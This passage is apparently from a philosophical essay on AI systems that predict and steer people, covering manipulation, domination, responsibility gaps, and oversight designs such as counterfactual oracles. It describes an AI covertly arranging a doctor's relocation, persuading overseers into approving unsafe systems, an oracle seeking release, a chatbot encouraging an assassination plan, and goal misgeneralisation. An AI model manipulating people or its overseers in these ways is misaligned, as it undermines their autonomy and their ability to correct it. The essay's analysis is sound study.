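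Even evidential reasoning recommends giving up the dollar only if the predictor is accurate enough. Let *p* be the chance that it predicts your choice correctly. The average payoffs are

Box B only: 3*p*

both boxes: 1 + 3(1 − *p*) = 4 − 3*p*

Taking only Box B pays better when 3*p* is more than 4 − 3*p*, which means *p* must be above two thirds. Participants in the 601-person experiment put the AI's accuracy at about 62 percent on average. At that accuracy, Box B alone is worth $1.86 and both boxes are worth $2.14. In the original puzzle, evidential reasoning favours one box once accuracy passes 50.05 percent, because a million dollars is so much more than a thousand.

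Some participants must have given estimates above two thirds, but that doesn't explain the result well, because people who took one box and people who took both gave similar estimates. Naito and Shirado suggest that the one-boxers differed in how closely they tied their final choice to the choice they expected themselves to make. Confusion about the game seems to be a simpler explanation for part of the effect, even though everyone had passed a comprehension check. In written comments, a few participants said they thought the AI would expect them to play safe by taking both boxes, so they took only Box B to surprise it, which under the rules would have left them with nothing.

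In the last experiment, 201 people played five rounds and learned after each one what the AI had predicted. For half of them, it always predicted that they would take both boxes. That prediction was wrong only about people who took one box, and those people got nothing. The share taking one box fell over the five rounds but was still 30.6 percent at the end, twice the 15.3 percent who did so with a random device in the earlier experiment. Some people therefore kept believing in the AI's power after it had repeatedly failed. The program never changed, but its predictions became more accurate because people adapted to it. Across both halves of the experiment, the predictions were right 50.7 percent of the time at first and 59.2 percent by the end.

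These participants were free to take both boxes, and more than half did. Nobody threatened or persuaded them. But without the supposed predictor, many of those who gave up the dollar would have kept it, so believing in a prediction changed their choice in a way that a prediction they never heard about would not. Whether this made them less free depends on whether the belief was reasonable. If the predictor really were right 95 percent of the time, taking one box could be a sensible response to the facts, as Nozick's puzzle was meant to show. But someone who takes one box because of a fake predictor is acting on a false belief that another person planted.

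An organisation could easily exploit this. In one of the imaginary situations, a company has already decided whether to offer you a job, based on a prediction of whether you will go to interviews elsewhere. Some people turned down another company's interview, even though this couldn't affect the decision. An employer who wanted loyal applicants would only have to announce that it had such a system. The predictor wouldn't have to be an AI. Across the imaginary situations, 36.6 percent of people gave up the sure option when the predictor was a human expert, a larger share than when it was an AI.

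### Steering by choosing the circumstances

Theologians worked out a detailed theory of steering by prediction centuries ago. *Middle Knowledge and the Problem of Evil* (Adams, 1977) recounts a fierce dispute in the 1580s between Jesuits and Dominicans over how God could direct history if people act freely. The Dominicans seemed to believe that God causes people's choices. The Jesuit Luis de Molina answered that God chooses only the circumstances, knowing what each person would freely do in them.

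Molina called this middle knowledge. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Middle Knowledge* explains that it lies between God's knowledge of what must be or could be true and God's knowledge of what will exist because God decides to create it. Through middle knowledge, God knows what each person would freely do in any given situation. God doesn't decide what they would freely do, but can use this knowledge to decide which situations to create.

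The Jesuits' favourite example came from the Bible. David is staying in the city of Keilah and hears that King Saul plans to attack it. He asks God whether Saul will come and whether the people of Keilah will hand him over, and God answers yes to both. David leaves, so neither thing happens. God's answers told David what would follow if he stayed, since they would have been false as forecasts of the actual future.

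A machine that knew how each person would respond to each of its possible actions would have something close to middle knowledge. Suppose it wants a city doctor to move to a village without one. It forecasts a 10 percent chance that she will move if she sees an advertisement, 25 percent if the job pays more, and 60 percent if an old friend who lives there invites her for a weekend. It arranges for the friend to think of inviting her. The doctor visits, likes the village, thinks about it for a week and takes the job.

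This example differs from Molina's theory, in which God knows for certain what people would do. Adams argues that not even God could know that. Nothing seems able to make it true that Saul would definitely have attacked if David had stayed. If Saul's character and intentions had forced him to attack, he wouldn't have been free, and if they hadn't, he might have acted out of character. At most, it could be true that Saul would probably have attacked. Adams notes that this would have been enough for a prudent David to act on. It would be enough for a machine too, so Adams's objection to Molina's theory doesn't apply to the machine's version.

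A machine can also make up for uncertainty by trying again. If the doctor turns down the job after her first visit, the machine can arrange something else. Suppose each attempt has a 60 percent chance of success, and one failure doesn't make the next more likely. At least one of five attempts would then succeed about 99 percent of the time. The doctor could refuse on any one occasion and still almost certainly end up in the village.

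But Molina's God creates the whole world and everyone in it, and knows how people would respond before creating them. A machine would arrive in a world it didn't make, among people with plans of their own, and would have to learn how they respond by watching them or experimenting on them. *Modest Molinism* (Bergmann 2024) describes a God who is more like this machine. Some theologians, called open theists, think that God doesn't know what free people will do. Such a God would still know everyone's motives, histories and weak points, and could direct people the way parents direct their children or con artists their victims, only much more effectively.

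### Whether complete control leaves room for freedom

Molina's critics have asked whether people could be free under that much control. Bergmann quotes the philosopher Dean Zimmerman, who is tempted to say that part of what being free means is not being under someone else's complete control. Zimmerman admits he has no proof of this, and Thomas Flint, who defends Molina, replies that without one there is no reason to accept it. Flint holds that a person whom God has placed in a situation can still refuse to do what God expects. If they refused, the statement about what they would do in that situation would have been false, and God would have had to plan around a different one.

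Bergmann argues from a story in the Gospel of Luke. Jesus sends disciples to fetch a donkey and tells them what to say to its owner, apparently knowing that the owner will let them take it. The owner seems to act freely. Bergmann argues that if he does, people would also be free in a world where God could arrange every choice in the same way, because the number of people God can steer does not affect whether any one of them is free.

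That seems right about a single choice, but it matters how many of a person's choices are steered. The doctor made up her own mind about the village. If the machine had also arranged her career, marriage and friendships, each decision might still have been hers, but the machine would have decided what sort of life they added up to. She would have had a different life without the machine, which isn't true of a machine that only predicted her choices and said nothing.

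Bergmann also thinks God's control is morally acceptable because God is perfectly good and has a creator's rights over people. A machine has no such rights, and its goodness would depend on the skill and intentions of its builders.

### What makes influence manipulative

Parents and con artists can know the people they influence equally well, so that knowledge can't distinguish good influence from manipulation. One common view is that manipulation bypasses reason. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein wrote in 2016 that an attempt to influence people is manipulative to the extent that it doesn't sufficiently engage their ability to reflect. On this view, the machine would be manipulating the doctor if it kept flashing the village's name on her screen until the name felt familiar, but not if it sent her accurate figures on pay and house prices.

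But a machine that predicts people well has little need to bypass their reason. Moti Gorin pointed out in 2014 that manipulators can succeed by giving people good reasons. The machine could search a thousand true facts about the village, tell the doctor the ones most likely to persuade her, and leave out the ones that would put her off. She would be reasoning properly from what it told her.

Other philosophers think that manipulators exploit weaknesses. On this view, the machine would manipulate the doctor if it sent the job offer at the end of a night shift, when she was too tired to think of objections. A persuader that makes claims faster than the listener can check them comes close to manipulation in this sense, and the AI that Hackenburg and colleagues tested seems to have won mainly by making more claims than its human rivals. But it is hard to say what counts as a weakness. The doctor's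 affection for her friend makes her easier to steer, though there is nothing wrong with it.

Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum combined weakness with secrecy in 2019, when they described online manipulation as hidden influence that exploits people's vulnerabilities. Secrecy is the most troubling part of the doctor's story. Her friend does want to see her, and everything she learns about the village is true, but she doesn't know that a machine arranged the visit to get her to move. If she would have gone anyway had she known, the secrecy made no difference. If she would have been angry and stayed at home, the plan worked only because it hid something she would have wanted to take into account.

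The best single check on a machine that steers people by prediction is probably to ask whether its influence would still work if they knew about it. Such a machine can steer people without interfering with their reasoning or exploiting their weak moments, but many of its plans would fail if it explained them. The check misses some open manipulation, such as a relative sulking until he gets his way.

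It also works badly when nobody has an aim to hide, as when users' approval helped train GPT-4o to flatter them. The philosophical accounts mostly describe someone trying to get another person to do something.

### An assistant that does what people ask

For many researchers, the main goal of AI safety is an AI that faithfully follows people's intentions. Mitelut and colleagues argue that people could lose control of their lives even to such an AI, because their intentions are not fixed. People form their intentions partly through dealing with the world, including the AI, so an assistant that learns what someone wants also influences what they will want later.

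Mitelut and colleagues define agency as people's power to control their present and future goals, which requires being able to foresee the results of one's actions and to change things. An AI could weaken both abilities without seeking power for itself. If it recommends a restaurant every evening, and its user usually agrees, it will learn to recommend a narrower range, and the user will gradually forget the rest without ever getting anything unwanted. They expect a system that is very good at satisfying preferences to drift this way, because people with fewer and simpler wants are easier to satisfy.

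They also simulated people taking advice from an AI that was truthful and didn't coerce anyone. The AI could change people's goals drastically even when its influence was ten to a hundred times weaker than other influences. This can happen when the other influences pull in different directions and mostly cancel out. Suppose that 10,000 events each push someone's tastes one unit in a random direction, left or right. The total shift is typically about 100 units. If an assistant also pushes left 10,000 times, by only a twentieth of a unit each time, its pushes add up to 500 units.

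A simulation like this shows that the effect is possible but doesn't measure how large it is in real life. People also change their goals because of teachers, books and marriages, and few people think they would be freer without them. An assistant would be worse than these influences if its users lost their alternatives or the ability to go back and reconsider, as happens to long-term wearers of the Whispering Earring.

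Mitelut and colleagues propose that AI systems treat protecting people's agency as a separate goal and limit their own influence on people's values. They think AI systems would increasingly have to judge for themselves what harms agency, because people are bad at noticing when they have lost it. If someone asks an assistant to make all their decisions, it must either obey and reduce their agency, or refuse and overrule their wishes by deciding what is good for them.

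### The overseer who never interferes

On Frankfurt's account, Black's device does not make Jones's act less free, because it never intervenes. The political philosopher Philip Pettit would say that Jones is still unfree, because Black can overrule her whenever he likes. The two views are compatible, since Frankfurt asks whether a particular act is free and Pettit asks whether a person is free.

For Pettit, freedom is the absence of domination. One party dominates another to the extent that it can interfere arbitrarily in choices the other is able to make. Interference is arbitrary if nothing forces the more powerful party to respect the other's interests as the other sees them. A horse whose rider lets it go where it likes is still not free, because the rider can pull the reins at any time.

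Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, applies this to superintelligence. In 1970 the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky said that, if people were lucky, computers might keep them as pets. Many researchers have since tried to work out how to ensure that a superintelligence would be kind. Sparrow argues that its kindness wouldn't make people free, because the pets of kind owners are still pets. People would survive only as long as the superintelligence allowed it, and they would have good reason to please it, as dogs try to please their owners.

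Sparrow argues that a superintelligent machine could deny people freedom even if it was friendly, asked them what they wanted and then did it. On his view, a government's power is compatible with its citizens' freedom only if they can stop it when its reasons don't convince them and, in the last resort, overthrow it. Nobody could overthrow a superintelligence of the kind that this debate assumes. Even if the machine were certain never to want to harm anyone, Sparrow thinks people would be free only if it were unable to harm them. He doubts that engineers could build that limit into something so much cleverer than they are. If they did fix its motives permanently, they would also make permanent any mistake they had made about what people want.

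This argument doesn't depend on the machine predicting or steering anyone. If the village doctor lived under such a machine and it had never predicted or steered her, she would be as dominated as if it had arranged her whole life. Pettit's view therefore explains what is wrong with being at someone's mercy even when they are kind, but it can't by itself explain why the arranged life seems so much worse.

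*Freedom, AI and God* (Luck 2024) tests Sparrow's argument about a friendly superintelligence by applying it to God. God could interfere in anyone's life, people couldn't remove God from power, and they could hardly meet God as equals. So if Sparrow is right, people who value their freedom should also hope that God doesn't exist. Anyone who hopes that God does exist, believer or not, must reject one of Sparrow's premises. Some atheists would happily accept the conclusion. For everyone else, the comparison suggests that domination may be worth accepting if the one who dominates is wise and good enough.

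### Whether better outcomes could be worth it

A paternalist would favor accepting a superintelligence's care, even if people lost independence. Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak has said that people should want to be "the family pet". If a machine could end war and cure most diseases, a great many people would die if its care were refused to preserve independence. Ill health and poverty also leave people with few choices, even when no one dominates them.

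The paternalist can even appeal to freedom as Pettit understands it. Many people already live at the mercy of a violent partner, an employer or a corrupt official, and a superintelligence could protect them. For someone controlled by a violent partner, a distant and well-meaning machine might be a great improvement. Pettit himself wondered, in a passage that Luck quotes, whether only "god-like creatures, machine-like creatures, or whatever" could maintain a state without domination.

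These are good reasons to think that domination by a machine wouldn't be worse than every alternative. They don't show that people would still be free, and Pettit counts paternalism as a clear example of domination, because the paternalist replaces people's own view of their interests with another. The reply also relies on the machine staying kind and being right about what is good for people. A patient who agrees to surgery can get a second opinion first, and can change surgeons or sue if things go wrong. If nobody could overthrow a superintelligence, people would have to judge it correctly before they handed over power. Those who agreed would also be deciding for everyone who refused and for people not yet born.

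## Who answers for an outcome a machine arranged

It is harder to know whom to hold responsible when a machine has arranged an outcome through other people's choices than when a surgeon has harmed a patient. In the earlier example, a machine got a city doctor to move to a village by having an old friend invite her for a weekend. Suppose one of her city patients then dies because his new doctor doesn't know his history. The machine, the company that runs it, the doctor who moved and her friend all contributed to the death, and each of the people involved has an excuse.

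### A controller who never has to act

The doctor might say that she couldn't have done otherwise, because the machine would have kept trying until she moved. Frankfurt (1969) argued in *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility* that being unable to do otherwise doesn't by itself excuse a person.

Frankfurt imagined several men who have each decided to do something. Somebody then threatens each of them with a terrible penalty unless he does it. One man stubbornly ignores the threat, and he is fully responsible. Another panics, forgets his own decision and acts out of fear, so he has an excuse. A more reasonable man takes the threat seriously and would have given in to it, but he acts for the reasons he already had, so Frankfurt held him fully responsible too.

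Someone might object that the reasonable man could still have defied the threat and accepted the penalty. Frankfurt therefore replaced the threat with Black, the hidden controller from the previous section, who leaves Jones no alternative. Since Black never has to step in, Jones is just as responsible as he would be if Black had never existed.

Black has to predict what Jones will decide, but he could do this even if earlier causes didn't settle everything. Frankfurt suggests that Jones's face might always twitch before one choice and never before the other.

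By this reasoning, the doctor can't excuse herself by pointing to what the machine would have done if she had refused. But unlike Black, the machine did act, by arranging the invitation, so she could still argue that being steered is itself an excuse.

### A person designed for one act

The philosopher Alfred Mele imagined a person created to carry out somebody else's plan. *Aborting the zygote argument* (Kearns, 2011) quotes the case in full. Diana wants a certain event to happen in thirty years. She lives in a deterministic universe, where the past and the laws of nature allow only one future, and she knows enough about both to work out what any fertilised egg would grow into. She assembles one, atom by atom, inside a woman named Mary. It grows into Ernie, a sane, well-informed and self-controlled man. Thirty years later, he thinks a matter over, judges a certain act to be best and does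 it, which causes the event Diana wanted.

Many people feel that Ernie isn't responsible for the act. De Marco and Cyr, in *Manipulation Cases in Free Will and Moral Responsibility, Part 1*, set out the argument that philosophers build on such cases:

1. The manipulated person is not responsible for the act.
2. Nothing relevant to responsibility separates the manipulated person from an ordinary person in a deterministic universe.
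3. So ordinary people in a deterministic universe are not responsible for what they do.

Mele supported the second premise by imagining another universe in which the same egg forms by ordinary conception and Ernie lives the same life in every detail. Ernie has no say in either universe about the egg, the laws of nature or the state of the world when his life began, so it would be odd if he were responsible in one and not the other.

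A "hard-line" reply accepts that the manipulated person is responsible. Frankfurt took this view because he thought responsibility depends only on what goes on in people's heads around the time they act, not on how they came to have their motives. In *Zygote Argument Remixed*, John Martin Fischer imagines that Ernie's parents conceived him with the intention that he would one day perform a particular act. Fischer argues that their intentions don't affect whether the adult Ernie is responsible for it.

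This reply is harder to accept when the manipulation comes later in life. In another of Mele's cases, a team of psychologists erases the values of Sally, one of the kindest people on Earth, and gives her a murderer's values while she sleeps. She wakes up wanting to kill a neighbour, finds that the wish fits everything she now cares about, and does it. Few people would blame her as much as the murderer whose values she was given. Some hard-liners answer that she is responsible but less so, since acting well has become much harder for her. Michael McKenna instead starts with ordinary people in a deterministic universe. An open-minded person doesn't know whether they are responsible, so if Sally doesn't differ from them in any relevant way, that person shouldn't be sure that she isn't responsible.

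A "soft-line" reply is an attempt to find a difference between manipulation and ordinary causes. Perhaps manipulated people have an excuse because they are carrying out someone else's plan, or because the manipulator bypassed their ability to shape their own values. De Marco and Cyr give a counterexample to each suggestion. If a freak electromagnetic storm had changed Sally in the same way, she would seem just as blameless, even though nobody planned the change. Diana didn't bypass any of Ernie's abilities, because she did all her work before he had any.

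Kearns asks why Ernie is supposed not to be responsible. If the reason is that earlier causes fixed his actions, the argument is circular. If the reason is that Diana planned them, he differs from ordinary people, whose lives nobody planned. This is a strong objection to using Ernie's case to argue against responsibility in general. But being a tool in someone else's plan could still be an excuse, and that is what matters for people whom a machine has steered.

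The doctor has a weaker excuse than Sally. The machine changed what the doctor encountered but not her values, so she is responsible for how she handed over her patients. If it had spent ten years changing what she cared about, she would have a better excuse, although there would be no particular day on which she stopped being responsible. The company that runs the machine is badly placed to criticise her. Patrick Todd has argued that a manipulator has no standing to blame the person manipulated. *Resisting Todd's moral-standing zygote argument* disputes only his explanation, which is that nobody in a deterministic universe is to blame for anything.

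### People who don't know what they are part of

In practice, ignorance will often be a better excuse than lack of freedom. The friend who invited the doctor did not know that a machine was steering the doctor toward a move. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) describes how an AI agent could commit a crime by dividing it into innocent-looking jobs and hiring a different person for each. AI agents have already begun to hire people. On a site called RentAHuman, an agent offered to pay someone to bring its user a cold Pepsi at the door of a Barcelona club at exactly 19:30.

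If one of these jobs turned out to be part of a robbery, there might be nobody to convict. The hired people didn't know about the robbery, and criminal law generally treats an unknowing helper as an innocent agent. The user may have asked only for something legal. The law doesn't recognise the AI as a person or as having a guilty mind.

People who know what they are doing remain responsible even if a machine encourages them. In 2021 Jaswant Singh Chail told a companion chatbot that he planned to kill Queen Elizabeth II, and the chatbot called the plan "very wise". Police later found him on royal grounds with a crossbow and arrested him. The judge found that the chatbot's encouragement was part of the reason for the crime, but didn't decide whether the chatbot was culpable. Krook thinks that a human who said the same things would probably have been guilty as an accessory, since English courts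 treat even very little encouragement as enough.

Krook proposes making users and hired helpers strictly liable, without proof of fault, for risks that are common knowledge. Developers would be strictly liable for harm to the public. This would leave fewer crimes that nobody answers for, but it seems harsh on the helpers, who know less about the plan than anyone else.

### The responsibility gap

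The company behind the machine has an excuse too. It can say that it never told the machine to move the doctor and couldn't have foreseen that it would. Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that this excuse is often sound. People ordinarily hold the operator responsible for what a machine does when it works as its manual describes, and the manufacturer when it doesn't. Someone who burns down a house with a candle is to blame, but if the candle explodes, its maker is. Both judgements assume that somebody could have known how the machine would behave.

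Learning machines break that assumption. Matthias imagines a lift system that adapts to traffic in an office tower and one day leaves an executive stranded for half an hour, so she misses an important meeting. The system has been changing its own settings since it was installed, and because it learns by trial and error, some mistakes are unavoidable. The manufacturer could neither predict nor prevent this one. Matthias concludes that society must either give up such machines, which he considers unrealistic, or accept harms that nobody can fairly be held responsible for.

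He adds that people can't supervise a machine that has more information than they do or acts too fast for them to follow; both would be true of a superintelligence.

*The Accountability Horizon* (2026) calls those who think the gap can't be closed fatalists, and those who think existing institutions can cope with it deflationists. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025) denies that autonomous AI causes a gap. Kiener goes further in *AI and Responsibility* and argues that too many people are responsible. He defines responsibility as answerability, the duty to explain oneself to the people one has harmed. On his view, people are answerable for a harm if they helped cause it and had a duty to guard against harms of that kind, even if they did nothing wrong.

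Kiener starts from the case of a careful lorry driver who kills a child through sheer bad luck. The driver isn't to blame, but it would be appalling for him to tell the parents that the death had nothing to do with him. Kiener then imagines a self-driving car whose software, written by Carol, mistakes a gap in the fog for a clear road and speeds up. Dan, the owner, has fitted tyres that save fuel but grip less well in the wet. The car crashes, and neither the software error nor the tyres would have caused the crash alone. Kiener concludes that Carol and Dan each have to answer for the whole accident, because one person's responsibility doesn't shrink when others are responsible too.

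Kiener's view closes the responsibility gap partly by asking less of the people responsible. He allows that "I did my best and failed" can be a sufficient answer, but Matthias was also concerned with who should pay. Bereaved parents might receive sincere explanations from many engineers, testers and regulators but no money.

*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) bases responsibility on duties that people accept in advance. Someone who agrees to guard against a machine's harms has an obligation before any harm occurs, and its scope determines what that person must answer for later, so no responsibility gap arises. Matthias's point about supervision is a problem for this approach, because nobody can fairly be blamed for failing to do the impossible. But people can choose whether to switch on a machine they know they can't supervise. Matthias thought society had no real choice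 about this, because it needed learning machines for work such as medical diagnosis and traffic control. That argument is much less convincing for a machine that steers people's opinions or careers, and whoever chooses to run one can reasonably be made to answer for the results.

### Whether the machine could answer for itself

A machine could bear responsibility only if it had the kind of free will that responsibility requires. *Can AI systems have free will?* (List, 2025) proposes three conditions for free will: the system pursues goals based on something like beliefs and desires, it has alternatives to choose from, and its beliefs and desires make the difference to what it does. List's test for these conditions is whether people need to describe the system in these terms to explain its behaviour well. A thermostat fails because a simpler mechanical explanation works just as well.

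A system can be predictable and still make choices. List's friends can predict that he will order a drink without alcohol, but he still chooses it. Following fixed rules doesn't rule out choice for a computer either. A complete description of its circuits may allow only one next step, but a description of its beliefs and goals leaves several options open, and List thinks the second description is the relevant one.

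*Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* (Keshet, 2026) denies that language models have free will. Keshet argues that responsible agents have thoughts that mean something to them, and that they treat their actions as their own. A thermometer that wrongly shows 22°C is faulty but not mistaken, because the number means something only to the people who read it. Keshet thinks a language model's words, too, mean something only to their readers. The model calculates probabilities for possible next fragments of text and picks one partly at random, which Keshet doesn't consider a decision. Responsibility therefore stays with the people and institutions that build and use the model.

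List and Keshet agree that randomness doesn't make anyone free. They disagree about whether the beliefs and goals that explain a machine's behaviour are really its own. Keshet argues that they aren't, partly because models learn to predict text. But developers now also train models by rewarding success at long tasks, which makes explanations in terms of goals more useful. That doesn't show that a model's words mean anything to it, so it doesn't answer Keshet's main objection.

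Even on List's view, free will isn't enough for responsibility. Great apes probably have free will, but a responsible agent must also be able to think about right and wrong. A superintelligence might well be able to do that, but holding it responsible would still achieve little if nobody could punish it or make it pay compensation.

For weaker systems, *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) recommends finding ways to hold accountable either the AI or something connected with it, such as its owner. Sometimes there may be no owner to find. For example, people might come to trust a particular AI to settle a certain kind of dispute and keep using it after its owner has gone.

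### Five hundred changed minds

All these accounts assume that somebody can show what the machine did. Suppose a system talks to 10,000 people about a proposed law and raises support for it from 40 to 45 percent. If the conversations put nobody off, about 500 of the 4,500 supporters changed their views because of the system, and the other 4,000 would have supported the law anyway. Nobody can tell which supporters are which, so the chance that the system accounts for any one supporter's view is 500 ÷ 4,500, or about 11 percent.

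Civil courts usually ask whether a claim is more likely true than not. If the supporters later regretted the law and sued one at a time, all 4,500 would lose, though about 500 of them would be right. In general, if support is *p*₀ without the system and *p*₁ with it, the chance for each supporter is

(*p*₁ − *p*₀) / *p*₁

This chance is more than half only if the system more than doubles support. If support had risen from 4 to 9 percent, the chance would be 56 percent. All 900 supporters could then win, including 400 whom the system hadn't affected.

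Asking people for their views before and after the conversation helps less than one might expect, because some people change their minds anyway. The numbers might look like this:

| Out of 10,000 people | Left alone | Contacted |
|---|---|---|
| Began to support the law | 800 | 1,100 |
| Stopped supporting it | 800 | 600 |
| Overall change | 0 | +500 |

The system won 300 new supporters and kept 200 who would otherwise have left. Those 200 held the same view before and after, so neither they nor anyone else would notice that the system had affected them.

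This makes consent hard to judge afterwards. Every supporter can sincerely say "I made up my own mind", and most of them are right. An operator who wants consent therefore has to get it beforehand from everyone the system will contact, and tell them what the system is trying to achieve. Even that leaves out everyone else who will live under the law. Blame is just as hard to assign. If the law turns out to be cruel, no supporter can show that the system was the reason for their support, and the operator can say of each supporter that the system's influence is unproven.

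Compensation is easier, because a court could base it on the total. If each changed view had cost its holder £900, the operator would owe about £450,000, and each of the 4,500 supporters could receive £100. The operator would pay the right amount, though most of the money would go to people whose views it hadn't changed. The Supreme Court of California took a similar approach to a related problem in *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980). The plaintiff couldn't tell which company had made the drug that harmed her, so the court allowed her to recover damages from manufacturers according to their shares of the market.

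### Proving the total

An experiment can measure the total effect without identifying whose views changed. The operator randomly selects some of the people the system would otherwise contact and stops it from contacting them. With 10,000 people in each group and the support levels above, the 95 percent margin of error is about 1.4 points, so the system changed roughly 360 to 640 people's views. With only 500 people in each group, the margin would be about 6 points, so the result could be due to chance.

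Suppose the law then passes by 300 votes, and people vote as they said they would. Each person who switches from no to yes changes the margin by two votes, so even 360 switches would change it by 720. The experiment would be good evidence that the law would have failed without the system, although no one could tell from it which voters had switched.

The operator has to choose the comparison group before the system starts, because once it has talked to everyone there is nobody left to compare them with. If people discuss the law with their neighbours, opinions in the comparison group will shift too and the effect will look too small, so it may be better to have the system contact nobody in some whole towns. The final measurement should be made close to the date of the vote, because most of the change may wear off within months, as it did in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues. Investigators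 would also need a record of whom the system contacted, what it wrote and what outcome it was aiming at.

Usually only the operator can run such an experiment or keep such records. According to Müller's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), someone with a claim against a digital company already has to identify the right legal entity, prove what it did and perhaps what it intended, find a court that will hear the case, and get the judgment enforced. A person who can't tell whether the system changed their mind is unlikely to bring a claim.

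### When the machine saw it coming

Matthias's gap arises only if nobody could have foreseen the harm, but a machine that predicts people well may have predicted it. If the company's records show that the machine gave a 30 percent chance that when the doctor left, one of her patients would come to serious harm, the company can't say that the harm was unforeseeable.

In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand suggested that people are negligent if they fail to take a precaution that costs less than the probability of the harm multiplied by its size. By this formula, a forecast can make an otherwise reasonable omission negligent. Suppose a £50 check would prevent a loss of £100,000. An operator who reasonably puts the risk at one in a million can sensibly skip the check, because the expected loss is only 10 pence. But if the system has forecast a 2 percent risk, the expected loss is £2,000 and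 skipping the check is negligent.

The forecast counts against the operator only if somebody could have read it. Matthias points out that people can't inspect a neural network to see what information it holds; they can only test its behavior. A forecast that exists only as a pattern of numbers inside the machine gives its operator no warning. But an operator who could have asked the machine about likely harms, and didn't, has a much weaker excuse.

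If readable forecasts can be used to prove fault, operators may prefer machines that don't produce them. To prevent this, the law could treat a machine's forecasts as its operator's knowledge, much as it often treats a company as knowing what its employees learn at work. That would remove the incentive to avoid asking for forecasts, but it would also make operators liable for warnings that nobody could have read. A fairer rule would treat operators as knowing only what they could have learned by asking the machine.

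Operators may also know how often harm will occur without knowing which cases will cause it. Matthias dismisses such statistics, because knowing that 97 percent of lifts work almost perfectly doesn't guarantee that a particular lift will. That is a good reason not to blame anyone for failing to predict a particular failure, but it doesn't excuse the decision to run the system. If one conversation in a thousand leads to serious harm, an operator who starts 10,000 conversations should expect about ten harms, and can't call them unforeseeable just because nobody knew who the victims would be.

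## How such a system could be overseen

Unlike courts, which usually act after a harm, overseers are supposed to prevent it, typically by watching what a system does and stopping it if they disapprove. This is harder when the system predicts and steers people, because the overseers are among the people it predicts and may influence. A bridge inspector does not have this problem, because a bridge can affect the inspector's opinion only through its actual condition.

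Suppose half of all candidate systems are safe, and overseers approve 95 percent of the safe ones. If they approve only 10 percent of the unsafe ones, about 90 percent of approved systems are safe. But if unsafe systems are so persuasive that even careful overseers approve 90 percent of them, only about 51 percent of approved systems are safe, barely more than the 50 percent among all candidates.

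A superintelligent AI can influence its overseers without planning to. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) points out that training on people's ratings rewards answers for their effect on the raters. Adding overseers helps little if the system affects them all in the same way. Evidence that the overseers' opinions can't alter is stronger. Examples include a record of what the developers rewarded during training, or a comparison between people who have used the system and people who haven't.

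### Oracles that gain nothing by influencing readers

One proposal is to keep the prediction and remove the steering by building an oracle, an AI that only answers questions. Its answers can still change what people do. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) assumes a worst case in which the oracle may be arbitrarily intelligent, at least one of its possible answers would lead people to release it, and release would bring it the highest possible reward. An oracle that only maximises reward would give that answer. If the operators always switched it off before reading anything, it would gain no reward from either persuading them or answering correctly.

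Armstrong and O'Rourke's solution, the counterfactual oracle, works like this:

1. People ask a question whose answer they can later measure, such as a company's profit next year.
2. The oracle writes its answer, and a random device decides whether anyone will read it.
3. Usually, say 99 times in 100, the operators switch the oracle off with a reward of zero and only then read the answer.
4. The rest of the time, nobody ever reads the answer. An automatic system stores it, waits for the real figure and rewards the oracle by a proper scoring rule.

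The reward is therefore

reward = *I* × *S*(*F*, *o*)

where *F* is the real figure, *o* is the oracle's answer, *S* is the score, and *I* is 1 if the answer stays hidden and 0 if people read it. Only hidden answers count, and a hidden answer can't change *F*. The oracle gets the best expected reward by giving the average value that *F* would have if nobody read its answer. An oracle that could talk anyone into anything would earn no more than one that couldn't.

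In the earlier example of the bank run, published forecasts of 0, 50 and 100 percent would all have come true, so an accurate forecaster could choose the bank's future. A counterfactual oracle has no such choice. If the chance of a run is 5 percent when nobody publishes a forecast, its best answer is 5 percent. (On the curve used there, publishing that answer would calm depositors and cut the real chance to 0.7 percent, so the forecast would turn out slightly wrong.)

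Armstrong and O'Rourke tried the method on a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 invented companies. When people read a forecast for a company, its profit became 70 percent of what it would have been otherwise, plus 60 percent of the forecast. A company that would have earned 6 therefore earned 7.8 after a forecast of 6. An oracle graded on published forecasts would do best to announce 10.5, because 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. That forecast would be accurate, but publishing it would have raised the profit by three quarters. The counterfactual oracle learned to answer 6. Its error fell to zero on hidden answers but not on published ones.

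*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) reaches the same conclusion by diagramming causes and effects. Events in the world where people read the oracle's answer don't affect its reward, so the oracle has no incentive to change that world.

### What the hidden answers cost

The oracle learns only from answers that nobody reads. If the operators hide 1 percent of its answers, they have to ask 100,000 questions to get 1,000 graded answers, and they must do without those 1,000 even if one is a flood warning. They can't get around this by asking a second oracle the same question, because the first might then forecast a world in which people had read the second one's answer, rather than a world without oracles.

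*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) proposes a variant in which the answers are hidden from people only in an imagined world that the machine uses for planning. People then get every answer, but the design depends on how well the machine models a world where nobody sees the answers.

Some questions suit a counterfactual oracle much better than others:

| Question | Does the answer help the reader? |
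|---|---|
| How much rain will fall next week? | Yes, because the forecast doesn't affect the rain |
| Where will a famine start if nobody gets a warning? | Yes, because the reader wants to prevent it |
| What will this share cost after investors read the forecast? | No, because the oracle describes a market that hasn't read it |
| Will this new treatment work? | Only if doctors test the treatment even when the answer stays hidden |
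| What will happen if we follow your plan? | No, because nobody can follow a plan that nobody has read |

The last row is a serious limitation, since much of what people would want from a superintelligence is advice.

Greater intelligence doesn't weaken the argument itself, which concerns only what earns a reward. But it depends on two assumptions, that nothing can interfere with the automatic grading and that training produces a system that really pursues the reward. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes an agent trained to collect a coin that was always at the end of a video game level. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the end of the level. An oracle could likewise learn an aim that matched its reward only during training.

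The design also places no limits on the people who read the answers. In Max Tegmark's story, the AI stayed confined and did what the Omega Team asked, and the team used the AI's work to take over the world.

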